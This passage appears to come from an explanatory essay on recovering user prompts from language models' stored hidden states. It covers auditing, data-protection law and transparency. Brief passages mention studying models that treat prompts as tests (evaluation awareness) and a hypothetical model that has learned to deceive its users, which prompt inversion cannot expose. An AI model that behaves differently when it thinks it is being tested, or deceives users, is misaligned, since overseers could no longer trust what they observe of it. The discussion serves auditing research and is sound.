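The same design could help researchers study evaluation awareness. They could train one copy of a model to treat a certain prompt format as a test and another to treat it as ordinary use. Both copies would receive the same prompt, however artificial, so a difference in the descriptions could not come from the prompt alone.

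### An auditor who has only stored states

An auditor who has stored states but no transcript gains a lot by reconstructing the prompt. How much they can recover depends on what the company stored.

| Stored object | What the recovery results cover |
|---|---|
| Hidden states at every position in one layer | Exact recovery in tests, given the model's weights up to that layer |
| Key–value cache | Nikolaou and colleagues name it as a possible source of a leak but did not test it |
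| Last-token state alone | Exact recovery possible in principle under the theorem, but no efficient method |
| Model weights | Not covered, since the results concern prompts and not training data |

A key–value cache stores vectors that attention has computed for earlier positions, so that the model need not recompute them for each new token. The cache is probably at least as revealing as a state matrix. In the first layer of a model with rotary positions, each value vector depends only on the token at its own position. Someone with the weights could therefore try to identify that token by comparing its value vector with those of every token in the vocabulary, without knowing any of the preceding text.

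An auditor who recovers the prompt from one layer can run the model on it and compute the states at every other layer, which puts them in the same position as someone who started with the transcript. An auditor without the weights cannot run a search such as SIPIT and would need a trained inverter or verbaliser instead.

An auditor who has both the transcript and the stored states can recompute the states from the transcript and compare them with the stored ones. If someone altered the transcript, the two sets would almost surely differ. The same check could reveal undisclosed steering. It works only if the differences are larger than rounding error. The company must also be unable to replace the stored states, since it could otherwise rewrite the transcript and compute new states to match.

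### Stored states as user text

Nikolaou and colleagues call hidden states "the prompt in disguise" and argue that any company that stores, caches or transmits them is handling its users' exact words. They conclude that hidden states should be subject to the same data-protection duties as prompts.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a medical diagnosis and later asks the company to delete the conversation. If the company deletes the text but keeps the model's internal states at every position, the company can still recover the question, and so can anyone else who has those states and the model's weights.

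Nikolaou and colleagues contrast their view with a 2024 discussion paper by Hamburg's data protection commissioner. By their account, the commissioner argued that a language model's weights are not personal data because training turns texts into abstract mathematical representations. They point out that this argument is about training data, not the states a model computes when someone uses it. The two positions are compatible because training adjusts the same weights in response to an enormous number of texts, whereas a state matrix comes from a single prompt.

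In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, said authorities should judge case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. That opinion also concerns trained models, so it does not settle the status of stored states.

European data-protection law covers information about identifiable people, and whether someone is identifiable depends on the means reasonably likely to be used to identify them. Whether a prompt can be recovered in practice therefore matters more than a proof that different prompts have different states. There is a strong case that the law covers states computed from personal information if they are available at every position, since recovering a short prompt from them can take less than a minute. But nobody has shown exact recovery from the last-token state of a long document, and some documents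 must share a state at 16-bit precision.

Hidden states can pose a privacy risk even when the exact text can't be recovered. An inverter that recovers half the words might still reveal a name and a diagnosis. Some prompts, though, contain no personal data. "What is the capital of France?", stored with no link to a user, identifies nobody, whether it is kept as text or as hidden states. A reasonable rule is to give a full set of states the same protection as the text it came from, and to judge single states by what current inverters can recover from them.

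### Does identification make a model more transparent?

Nikolaou and colleagues write that their result has "direct implications for transparency". They argue that if states preserve the whole input, auditors have a reliable starting point for causal experiments and probes, and can't blame a probe's failure on information missing from the states.

Auditors usually want to know what a model did with its prompt. Suppose one model answers honestly and another has learned to deceive its users. Both can give every prompt a different state, so a perfect inverter would recover the same prompt from either model's state. The auditor therefore cannot determine which model is deceptive by recovering the prompt, although other information in the states might reveal it.

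Injectivity makes stored data more transparent, because someone who has the states and the weights can recover what a user wrote. It does not make the model's reasoning more transparent in the same way. It also means that claims about verbalisers need stronger evidence. Any state a verbaliser receives may contain enough information to recover the text that produced it, so researchers need to compare the verbaliser's answers with those of a capable model given only the text.
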